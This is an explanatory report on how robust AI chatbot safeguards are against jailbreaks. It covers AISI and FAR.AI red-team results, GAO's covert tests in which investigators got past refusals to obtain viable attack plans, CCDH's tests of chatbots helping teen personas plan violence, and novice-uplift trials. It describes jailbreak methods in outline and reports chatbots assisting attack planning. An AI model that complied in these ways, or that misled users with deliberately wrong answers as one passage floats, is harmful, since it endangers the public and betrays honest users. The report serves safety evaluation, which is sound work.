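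AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says that AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested, though the effort needed had risen sharply for some of them. An expert needed 10 minutes to get one leading system to answer requests about biological misuse, but the same task took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, on another system released six months later.

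The 40-fold figure compares only two systems, on one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it does not show how fast chatbots in general are improving. The tests also required different work from the expert, who found and applied a publicly known weakness in the 10-minute test but had to develop a new jailbreak in the 7-hour one. Much of the improvement may therefore be that ready-made methods no longer work, which helps a good deal against people who can only copy them. AISI credits the improvement to better refusal training, real-time monitoring, and companies' efforts to find and fix universal jailbreaks quickly.

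Later tests have also taken hours rather than minutes. AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-step tasks. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, AISI needed hours to find a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange and days to extend it to longer tasks.

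The time it takes to defeat safeguards depends on the attackers' tools as well as on the safeguards. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that testers had spent more than 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against its defences without finding a universal jailbreak, although they did find narrower ones. The next month, AISI published a more powerful automated method. Such methods can also make more attempts than any person would. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an AI system that refused to explain how to make a lethal mixture, then gave full instructions after AISI's testers had sent it thousands of automated prompts. A company can limit that kind of attack by watching for accounts that behave this way, but a test of the model alone would not measure this protection.

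### Companies, open models and capability

In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reports that the AISI red team he leads took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some companies' latest models and about 5 hours to jailbreak others. AISI attributes such differences mainly to how much work companies put into building and testing their defences, and to which products they choose to protect.

Safeguards on open-weight models have improved much less, because anyone who has a copy can easily remove them and the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies that other people run. AISI's experts defeated these safeguards about as quickly as those on some companies' poorly defended products.

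More capable models were, on average, slightly harder to fool in a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI. People attacked many different models, and AISI compared the success rate of the attacks on each model with the model's score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The R² was 0.097, meaning that differences in capability accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies notes that this effect was small beside the 40-fold difference, which came from targeted investment.

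GPQA is a crude measure of capability, and most models in such a comparison also differ in how their developers trained and protected them. Capability could therefore still help when everything else is equal, but given this result, a model's general ability is not enough to infer that its safeguards are good.

### What a search for jailbreaks costs

AISI does not name the models behind most of its comparisons, but FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, names the models in its public ranking, which began in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) defines robustness as the amount of money an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak.

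The researchers assembled 67 building blocks, adapted mostly from public sources, and combined them automatically. They tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer on four leading models, using 360 harmful requests divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

To save money, the researchers dropped weak combinations early. To stay in the test, a combination had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. The researchers ran the remaining combinations on all 72 requests in that domain and called a combination universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them. An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found that it complied, was relevant and contained enough of the harmful information requested.

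| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert choices | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The effort needed to defeat the safeguards therefore varied more than a hundredfold between models on sale at the same time. Expertise also mattered a great deal where the safeguards were weak. On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations worked in at least one domain, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations.

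Some combinations might work against Fable 5 and Sol even though 1,000 attempts produced no successes. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would miss them all about 5% of the time, so the true share could be as high as 0.3%. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound of the same kind, and the real cost could be far higher.

The bound also applies only to this way of searching. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to a model's replies, and those methods work best against well-defended models. So AISI's jailbreak of Fable 5 does not contradict Fable 5's clean result here.

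The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ranking of the models, which stayed the same under two methods of calculating cost. The headline figures divide the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, by this method, a universal jailbreak for hacking on Grok cost $24, the lowest figure for any of Grok's domains. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who needs just one jailbreak, has to confirm that it works reliably, and gains little from ten near-copies of the same idea. For this attacker, hacking cost $206, the most of the four domains in which Grok failed. Both methods assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so a member of the public could not expect to get a jailbreak for either price.

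These tests report their results in minutes of expert time, dollars of computing or percentages of requests refused, which cannot be converted into one another. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models.

### Weapons of mass destruction and ordinary crime

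The effort needed to defeat safeguards depends about as much on the kind of harm as on the model. Davies reports that his team needed about 5 hours to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes to defeat its safeguards against other harmful requests. AISI found that some malicious requests needed no jailbreak because the model answered them.

FAR.AI's results show the same unevenness. None of the four models had a universal jailbreak for biological weapons, including the two that failed in every other domain. Ten of the expert's choices worked for biology on the earlier Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5, even though the numbers in the other four domains were similar or higher. The most likely explanation is that xAI strengthened its protection for biology in particular.

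The biology result is less certain than it looks because the graders may have missed some universal jailbreaks. People checked 600 of the graders' decisions and found that the graders had missed a third of the real successes in biology, the highest rate for any domain. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 requests would score about 67%, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate can't have been that high for every jailbreak, since the same graders recorded ten universal ones on Grok 4.3.

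Companies have reason to protect against biological weapons first, since one successful attack could kill a great many people. AISI adds that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend. A filter for detailed questions about dangerous pathogens inconveniences a small number of scientists, while one for questions about knives, cars, locks or medicines would inconvenience almost everyone. The experts who reviewed FAR.AI's test requests agreed less often about chemistry and explosives than about biology, because information about those subjects has more industrial and educational uses.

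Timm and colleagues excluded requests that are harmful only because of the user's stated purpose. Much ordinary violence and crime would fall into that group, so the leaderboard does not measure it. The researchers expect safeguards that fail for mass-casualty weapons to be weak elsewhere too, because developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and hacking. This is reasonable, but strong safeguards in one area do not imply strong safeguards in others, so Fable 5's strong result for explosives is no evidence that its safeguards would be equally strong against requests about assault or burglary.

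Direct evidence on ordinary harms is more limited. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) covers categories such as illegal activity, hate, and physical and psychological harm. Six models from Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Alibaba answered none of the plainly worded requests about physical and psychological harm and at most 2% of those about illegal activity. Some models did much worse under attack. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a Chinese open-weight model that was already weak on plain requests, failed 45% of the time under attack across the categories.

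Models themselves may be getting better at refusing to help with ordinary violence. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests cover violence, biology and hacking, and the company reports high refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra in all three. Half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so the scores do not only reflect Astra recognising its training examples.

On the available evidence, protection is strongest for biological weapons, varies greatly between companies for other mass-casualty weapons and hacking, and is probably weakest for ordinary violence and crime. Davies did not break down his category of other harmful requests, so the 10-minute figure is not specific to violence. Ordinary violence and crime are far more common than attacks with biological weapons.

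### From an expert's hours to a novice's

AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a jailbreak like the one that took its experts 7 hours. The experts practise full time, build their own tools, and can recognise a partial success that a beginner might mistake for another refusal. But AISI did not time any novices, and there is no fixed rate for converting expert time into novice time.

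If someone has published a method that still works, a novice only needs the time to find and copy it, not the hours an expert would need to develop one. AISI's 10-minute result came from a publicly known weakness, and FAR.AI estimates that a person could find some of the building blocks behind its successful jailbreaks in about 15 minutes of searching. Combining them is harder. FAR.AI's software did this automatically, but a novice would have to do it by trial and error.

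Published methods also stop working once companies block them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. Timm and colleagues adapted the methods they found instead of copying them, because they expected companies to have blocked widely circulated versions. A novice's success with a well-maintained product probably depends mainly on how long a working method stays public before the company blocks it, which the tests of expert effort do not measure. However, a method that works on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model keeps working.

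CNAS proposes that officials judge a jailbreak partly by its "diffusion", meaning how many people could obtain or reproduce it. A method that only one specialist team can use ranks low, and a prompt that anyone can copy from a website ranks high. The proposal followed a dispute in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon and other companies reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially narrow. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew it. Whether the jailbreak helped anyone beyond those researchers would depend largely on whether others could repeat it.

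Novices can also look for a chatbot with weaker safeguards instead of a better way to get past strong ones. Someone who could never get past Fable 5 might succeed with Grok 4.5, or with an open-weight model that no longer refuses anything. If the models give similarly useful help, the best safeguards on the market protect against such a person no better than the worst ones do. A weakly protected model may also be less capable, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are both leading commercial models.

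### Whether the answers stay accurate

A jailbreak can get a model to answer but make its answer worse. Souly and colleagues reported an early sign of this in their 2024 work on StrongREJECT, a test of jailbreaks. When they applied jailbreaks to ordinary general-knowledge questions, the models' scores fell.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss more carefully. Checking whether instructions for a weapon are correct takes an expert and is itself risky, so they used harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about maths or biology, used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals, and marked the answers. The "tax" is the share of normal accuracy lost:

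$$\text{tax} = \frac{a_{\text{normal}} - a_{\text{jailbroken}}}{a_{\text{normal}}}$$

Here accuracy, *a*, is the proportion of correct answers, and the jailbroken figure leaves out questions the model still refused. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 normally solved 93.9% of a set of school maths problems. The most damaging jailbreak cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. The largest relative loss in the study was 92%.

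Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, and there was no consistent link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much accuracy it took away. The losses were also smaller when jailbreaks were used against a commercial model's own refusals. Two jailbreaks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer reworded maths questions more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy for that model was 26%. Larger versions of Llama lost about as much accuracy as smaller ones, so in early 2025 it was reasonable to think that a jailbreak would often make the answer much less accurate, even on a better model.

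More recent evidence conflicts with this. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models, using five sets of mostly biological questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The researchers asked each question in ten ways and took the best result, to imitate an attacker trying to get the most out of a jailbreak. Most of their jailbreaks also came from experienced red-teamers, whereas Nikolić and colleagues used methods from academic papers. Both choices may help explain why the two studies got different results for capable models.

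The strongest attack, the automated method that AISI had published in February 2026, was also one of the least damaging to accuracy, reducing Opus 4.6's by about 2%. On 25 harmful biology prompts, it got past Anthropic's filter between 92% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. Zhu and colleagues advise companies not to count on a loss of accuracy when they argue that a model is safe. AISI's experience supports this, since its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

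Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% relative to normal on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, the average loss was 40%, even for a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals. A jailbreak could still cause errors that a novice attempting something long and technical would struggle to notice. A planned assault or burglary is more likely to require a few simple facts, and if the pattern in biology extends to those subjects, the jailbroken answers would be nearly as good as normal ones.

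## Covert tests of chatbots in public use

Specialists ran most of the tests described so far, often with the developer's help and sometimes with the filters off. Covert testers sign up like any other customer, so they face the same safeguards as the public, and the company can't prepare for them. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that worked with the broadcaster CNN, have both tested chatbots this way by asking for help with violent attacks. Both obtained help, but GAO's investigators had to get past refusals first, while CCDH's researchers were usually not refused.

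### GAO's four tests

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated 16 October and released on 18 November, reports tests from spring 2026. GAO tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 according to survey and web-traffic data. With advice from experts, it chose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled the platforms A to D without disclosing which was which.

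The results can't be used to rank the companies. Each platform was tested once, on one scenario, so any difference between two of them could come from the chatbot, the scenario's subject or luck.

*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the GAO report, describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began on the free versions and later paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. Their first prompts, taken from the US standards agency NIST, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, failed on all four platforms. They then improvised, basing each follow-up on the platform's last answer, until they had what they wanted. GAO says only that the investigators used common techniques for getting past safeguards.

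GAO decided in advance to end each test when the platform gave potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. All four platforms gave such information in under 12 hours.

The prepared prompts failed, which counts in the safeguards' favour because ready-made text is the easiest thing for a novice to copy. Adapting to the replies worked better, as it did in the automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but the people adapting were professional investigators who had started from the research literature. An invented identity changes what the company sees on the account but doesn't make the investigator using it any less skilled. GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so 12 hours is not an estimate for a novice.

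These tests are also compatible with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. GAO's investigators needed only one plan from each platform and could change their approach at every turn. That is easier than finding a universal jailbreak, and closer to what a person planning a single attack would need.

### How GAO checked the answers

GAO asked two specialists to assess the information, the commander of a fire department's bomb squad and a director who works on continuity of operations for an electric industry association. Most jailbreak tests instead rely on another model to judge whether an answer is useful. According to Brinsa, GAO's investigators also found and photographed suggested materials, checked whether buying them would trigger a reporting requirement, and visited suggested locations. They did not build a device, and safety and time constraints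 kept them from verifying every step.

GAO called the information viable if a person could probably carry out a plan based on it. This does not mean the attack would succeed, because that depends on things like traffic, weather and the police.

The plans contained mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, Associated Press, 2026) reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that investigators found an obstruction at the site in another case. Someone who visited the site would notice either error, and someone who didn't might fail because of it. Errors in technical instructions are harder for a beginner to catch, and GAO was probably least able to test those instructions, because it worked with experts to decide which parts it could check safely. For the parts it didn't test, "viable" means that people with relevant experience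 thought the information was good enough.

This is still better evidence of accuracy than most jailbreak studies have. It covers whether the answer is correct, which is the fifth step in the chain from request to crime, at least for the parts the investigators could check on the ground.

### Safeguards that came too late

GAO's prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, in the form of refusals, removed information or a suspended account. Brinsa adds that one company suspended the covert account after testing ended, and two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing. GAO could not tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. The investigators already had the information when the suspension and deletions happened.

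Suspending an account lowers an attacker's chance of success only if it happens between attempts. A suspension after the last answer can still alert the company and might lead to a call to the police, but it no longer keeps any information from the attacker.

OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy, so by the company's standard more than 99% were acceptable. The count doesn't show which responses supplied the tester's viable plan. The three that fell short may have contained the crucial information, in which case a failure rate below 1% was enough. Or much of the plan may have come from answers that individually complied with the policy. The second possibility would be harder for OpenAI to address, because better enforcement of the same policy would not fix it.

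News outlets disagreed over whether to say that the safeguards had failed. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of 11 outlets, contrasts GAO's written account with remarks by GAO's Kevin Walsh. In the written account, investigators triggered the safeguards and then circumvented them, while Walsh told reporters that the safeguards had failed. Both descriptions fit, because the platforms detected a problem but still gave the information.

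### The companies' replies

Mascaro reports that Anthropic accepted that a persistent tester can make a chatbot produce harmful content and said it took the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results. Google said it continued to improve its models and that GAO had tested earlier ones. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it worked to improve safety with each release. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four companies told GAO they had taken steps since the spring to improve their models and safeguards.

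Google's point about dates is fair, since companies replaced models in the seven months between the tests and the report's release. But general improvement doesn't show that these particular conversations would now end differently. Outsiders can't rerun them to check, because GAO withheld its prompts and did not link any result to a named model. It had a good reason, since publishing those details would help attackers, and it shared findings with companies that asked.

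The study's most serious limitation is probably that GAO had no control group attempting the same plans with a search engine and no chatbot. None of these replies, as the press reported them, mentions this.

### How much the missing control group matters

GAO's summary says that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms put it together in hours rather than weeks or months. The time saving is a claim about uplift, but GAO timed only the chatbots, so its tests provide no evidence about how long the same investigators would have needed without one. The claim may well be true, since a chatbot saves a lot of reading and can fit scattered facts to a particular place and date.

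The Center for Internet Security, a US nonprofit, reports in *An Examination of Generative AI and Physical Threat Planning* that three platforms gave detailed information on every topic it tested. It adds that ordinary open-source research would probably have turned up the same information.

A control group of the same size would not have helped much either. Suppose GAO had added four tests using only a search engine, with the same time limit. The table shows how often chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the chatbots if they made no difference, given the total number of successes.

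| Viable plans with a chatbot | Viable plans with a search engine | Probability by chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1.4% |
| 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 7% |
| 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 21% |
| 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 50% |

The result would have been convincing only if the search-engine group had failed completely. To detect a smaller difference, GAO would have needed to run dozens of tests, or to compare the time each took and the quality of each plan instead of counting successes.

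The small sample also limits what GAO can conclude about reliability. If each test independently succeeded with probability *p*, all four would succeed with probability $p^4$. That is 5% when *p* is about 47%, so the results are compatible with a method that works only about half the time. A single success on one platform gives almost no information about how likely a second attempt there is to work.

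GAO's main finding holds despite these limitations. GAO showed that viable information is available from public chatbots by obtaining it four times. Without a control group, though, its tests do not establish that the chatbots make attacks easier. GAO's conclusion that misuse of the technology is a growing risk to national and economic security depends on chatbots making attacks easier, so it needs evidence from elsewhere.

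### "Killer Apps"

CCDH and CNN ran their tests in November and December 2025. *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), Better Internet for Kids' notes on a CCDH briefing to a European audience, describes the set-up. The researchers created accounts for supposed 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots for information that would help with a violent attack. In each of the 18 scenarios, the user showed signs of violent intent and then asked questions without disguising them.

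CCDH counted about 75% of the 720 responses as assisting the user and 12% as discouraging violence. About 180 responses gave no help and about 86 discouraged violence, so at least 94 neither helped the user nor discouraged violence. Such replies withhold the information but do nothing about a child who has just hinted at an attack.

News accounts differ on whether eight of nine or eight of ten chatbots assisted. CCDH reported eight of ten in its briefing. The total of 720 responses is consistent with that figure, because ten chatbots tested on 18 scenarios gives exactly four responses per combination, while nine chatbots would not divide the total evenly.

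The chatbots varied widely. Claude refused to answer most of the questions, which CCDH took as proof that effective safeguards are technically possible. Another chatbot ended a response by wishing the user a happy and safe shooting. If every chatbot gave 72 responses and Claude assisted in fewer than half, the other nine must have assisted about 78% of the time or more on average.

Smaller differences between chatbots are less reliable. If the 72 responses were independent, a measured rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way, but they came in groups from the same scenario. If all responses within a scenario had the same outcome, each chatbot would in effect have faced only 18 tests, and the margin would be about 20 points. Claude's result stands out even with that wider margin, but an exact ranking of the chatbots in the middle would not be very reliable.

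### What the critics of "Killer Apps" got right

OpenAI called the method flawed and misleading. Google objected that the researchers had tested an older model, and said that Gemini had given no actionable information beyond what people can find in a library or on the open web.

Google's second objection, about uplift, has force. CCDH counted information on where to buy weapons, which ones would do the most harm, and the layout of buildings. Much of this is easy to find with a search engine, and "Killer Apps" had no control group either. A teenager might have learned as much about a building from a map website. The objection is less clearly right about choosing a weapon, because a chatbot can recommend one for the purpose, while a search engine returns pages to read and compare. The tests don't show how much such a recommendation would help an attacker.

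CCDH was testing whether chatbots respond to what a user has revealed, so the objection that the answers are also in a library doesn't address its complaint. The location of the knives in a shop is no secret, but if a customer has just talked about stabbing a classmate, most people would still expect a shop assistant to refuse to point them out, and to tell someone.

The model's age does not fully excuse its results, because a newer model does not always give fewer harmful responses. CCDH had earlier tested ChatGPT with questions from supposed 13-year-olds about subjects such as self-harm and getting drunk, and rated 43% of the responses harmful. When it put the same questions to GPT-5, which OpenAI had described as safer, it rated 53% harmful. Those questions covered different harms from the later test, and CCDH wrote them and rated the answers in both rounds. OpenAI's high refusal scores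 for GPT-6 Astra on violence suggest that newer models may refuse more reliably, but the company produced those scores itself, using jailbreak prompts rather than conversations like CCDH's.

CCDH campaigns for tighter regulation of chatbots, which the companies have an interest in avoiding. This is a reason to have someone else apply the marking criteria, particularly the distinction between assisting an attacker and answering an ordinary question. CCDH would have had to count many ordinary answers as assistance to turn a low rate into 75%, but the exact figure depends on where it drew that line.

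### A refusal overcome and a refusal never given

Both investigations tested Claude. It refused most of CCDH's plain questions, but a few months later it gave GAO's investigators viable information after they worked to get past its refusals. Anthropic may have changed the model in between, and the requests were different. Even without those differences, the results would be compatible, because a chatbot can refuse reliably when first asked and still comply when someone keeps trying.

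| | GAO | CCDH and CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 4 platforms, one test each | 10 chatbots, 720 responses |
| Apparent user | Adult with little knowledge of AI | 13-year-old |
| Reply to the opening requests | Refusal on all four platforms | Usually an answer |
| What the testers did next | Adapted their requests for up to 12 hours | Asked further plain questions |
| Check on the answers | Experts and site visits | Marked as assisting or not |
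| Control group | None | None |

"Killer Apps" concerns the second step in the chain from request to crime, which is whether the chatbot refuses. If it doesn't refuse, nobody needs a jailbreak, so the 7 hours that AISI's expert spent on one system are irrelevant. Everyone who asks gets the answer, including an angry teenager who would have given up at the first refusal. GAO's tests concern the later steps, where the user has to keep trying and find something that works. Failures at those steps help fewer people, who are more persistent and perhaps more serious.

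The causes probably differ too. GAO's investigators exploited the weakness that the laboratory experiments describe, in which a model refuses some versions of a request and answers others with the same aim. In CCDH's conversations, the questions were ordinary but became dangerous in light of what the user had written earlier. The chatbots may have failed to connect the two, a difficulty that reasoning models also had in the long-context experiments when they had to infer a harmful aim. Or they may have made the connection and answered anyway. CCDH's researchers can't tell which happened, because they saw only the replies.

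Training a model to refuse more questions would be a poor remedy for what CCDH found. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for the nearest hunting shop, and ten of them intend to hurt someone. Refusing the question would turn away 999,990 harmless people along with those ten. Now suppose eight of the ten had written something violent earlier in the conversation, as had 200 of the others, who were joking or working on a story. A chatbot that refused only in those conversations would turn away eight of the ten and 200 harmless people. These numbers are invented and favor this method, but they show why the earlier messages are a much better guide to intent than the question alone. All of CCDH's conversations included such messages.

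For the kind of failure GAO found, the equivalent context is the record of earlier refusals. Several refusals on the same subject give the company information about a user, however the next request is worded. GAO's results suggest that the four platforms did not use this information in time or did not give it enough weight.

### From availability to uplift

Covert tests are good evidence of what the public can get from a chatbot because they include every safeguard a customer would face. A company therefore can't reply that its filters would have caught the request. But testers can't see which safeguard acted, as GAO found with the deleted chat history.

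Measuring uplift would need a different design, though it could reuse parts of GAO's procedure. The testers would be novices instead of investigators posing as them. Researchers would randomly assign them to use either a chatbot or a search engine with its AI features off, and give both groups the same scenario and limit of 24 working hours. Experts would then judge the plans without knowing which group had written them. If 60% of the chatbot group and 50% of the search group produced a viable plan, the uplift would be 10 percentage points. If nobody in the search group did, it would be 60 points. GAO's observation that the chatbots could produce a viable plan would be true in both cases.

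Such a trial on a real attack would produce viable attack plans and novices who had practised writing them. Researchers have therefore mostly measured uplift with written tests, simulated computer systems and harmless laboratory work that uses similar skills.

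## Trials in which novices do written and computer tasks

The first trials found that chatbots gave little extra help. In 2024 RAND had a few dozen people plan a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. OpenAI gave similar written tasks to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Neither trial found a statistically significant effect of chatbot access, and OpenAI's participants gained at most 0.88 points on a ten-point scale. RAND's participants used public chatbots and complained about refusals, but OpenAI supplied a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, so refusals alone do not explain the small effects. Both trials used models that are now long outdated.

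### Fifty-seven novices and eight sets of tasks

A later trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger effect. The trial recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, alternating between chatbots and the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 to one condition, usually for a single task.

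Six of the eight task sets were written questions on subjects such as virology, human pathogens and laboratory methods. Participants had 90 minutes per question in four of these sets, and four or six hours in the other two. The 47 programmers did either coding tasks of up to five hours or a virology design exercise of up to 13 hours.

The chatbot group could switch freely between models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 was added halfway through. The control group used ordinary web search and avoided the AI summaries.

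Zhang and colleagues report that novices with chatbots were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the chatbot users were right roughly three and a half times as often but still got more than four in five answers wrong.

The marking partly explains why both figures are so low. In three of the sets, a participant had to pick every correct statement from a list and no others. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 attempts with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten, so the control group's 5.1% on the virology questions may be little better than guessing. But the chatbot users also did better when the researchers measured how close each answer was to the correct one, so the uplift does not depend on this marking.

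| Task set | Novices with chatbots | Compared with | Their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 27.7% | Novices, internet only | 5.1% |
| Virology questions | 27.7% | Experts | 22.2% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | Novices, internet only | 10.4% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | Experts | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | Experts | 32.5% |
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | Models alone | 49.2% |
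| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | Best model alone | 21.1% |
| Virology design exercise | 53.4% | Novices, internet only | 58.2% |

Novices with chatbots outscored the experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores, but the comparison favored the novices. The experts worked without AI and had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had 90. The control group's scores hardly changed with extra time, but experts would probably make better use of another hour.

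On most question sets, the best model working alone scored higher than novices who could consult several models. In molecular biology, its score was almost twice theirs. Participants who deferred more to the chatbots tended to score higher, so some of the gap probably came from participants overruling correct answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the novices outscored the best model. A model's own test score is therefore a poor estimate of how well a novice will do with its help.

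The virology design exercise was the only set of tasks on which chatbot users did no better. The researchers had given both groups the key research paper, and they suspect that finding it would have been the hardest part of the work. If they are right, much of the chatbots' help on the other tasks was quicker access to published research. In their notes, chatbot users more often described correcting a major mistake, which suggests another explanation. The exercise can't show which explanation is right, because only 15 people did it and the researchers had to drop three of the ten marking criteria for one part due to a missing instruction.

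### Where the 89.6% comes from

In the study, a language model searched the notes that participants wrote after each task for complaints about refusals or filters, and found them for 10.4% of the chatbot users. The abstract says the other 89.6% "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards, but nobody asked participants about this. The body of the paper more accurately describes the result as no indication of difficulty.

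It's unclear how many people the figure is based on. The percentages in this part of the analysis fit counts out of 77, but the whole study had only 57 people, so the researchers probably counted some participants once for each task set. The figure also isn't simply a count of refusals, because the same language model applied the label "LLM refusal" to 22.1% of the control group, who had no chatbot.

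Participants who didn't mention safeguards may have got past a refusal easily, or not bothered to write it down. Many probably never met one, because much of the material was ordinary laboratory biology that there is little reason to withhold. But when the researchers gave the virology design exercise to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of it.

Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them. They were novices in biology but may have been unusually good at getting answers from a chatbot.

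The study by Zhang and colleagues is nonetheless the most direct evidence linking weak refusals to novices. It gave novices sensitive biology tasks and commercial models that could refuse, and compared them with a control group. The jailbreak tests relied on specialists, GAO's investigators had no control group, and the Active Site laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, used models without safety classifiers. Zhang's novices gained a good deal even though the models could refuse. Measuring how much refusals held them back would have required a third group using the same models with refusals removed.

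They also suggest, but did not test, that a plausible wrong answer might deter misuse better than a refusal, because a determined user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. A chatbot that gave such answers would mislead honest biologists asking the same questions, and the biologists would have no way of knowing.

### How AISI scored written protocols

In an AISI study, non-experts wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for a virology procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol compared with those who used the internet alone. The 95% interval is 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

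AISI gives this odds ratio without the two groups' success rates, so the size of the gain is unclear. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 20% of the chatbot group had succeeded, a gain of 15 percentage points. If half of the internet group had succeeded, about 82% of the chatbot group would have, a gain of 32 points.

"Feasible" refers to AISI's ten-point scale for protocols. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing and the procedure would fail as written. AISI checked the scale by having selected protocols carried out in a laboratory, a step few other written tests have included.

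*Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, explains how AISI marks protocols written by models. Each level of the scale includes all the requirements of the levels below it. A language model marks a protocol by working up through the levels and stopping at the first requirement the protocol fails to meet. It does this ten times for each protocol, and AISI takes the median score. A protocol with one serious gap therefore gets a low score however good the rest is. This is sensible because a missing step can ruin an experiment.

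The automated grader is the weak point in these trials. Pencharz and colleagues describe a harmless stand-in task, planning the genetic modification of a petunia. When human experts checked a small sample of the plans that the grader had called feasible, they marked down more than 70% of them, usually because a plan had not named one component that the scale required and the grader tended to overlook. The experts were applying the scale as written, but Pencharz and colleagues wonder whether that requirement matters. After several rounds of revision, the automated scores correlated strongly with the experts' scores, but most of that work has to be repeated for every new task.

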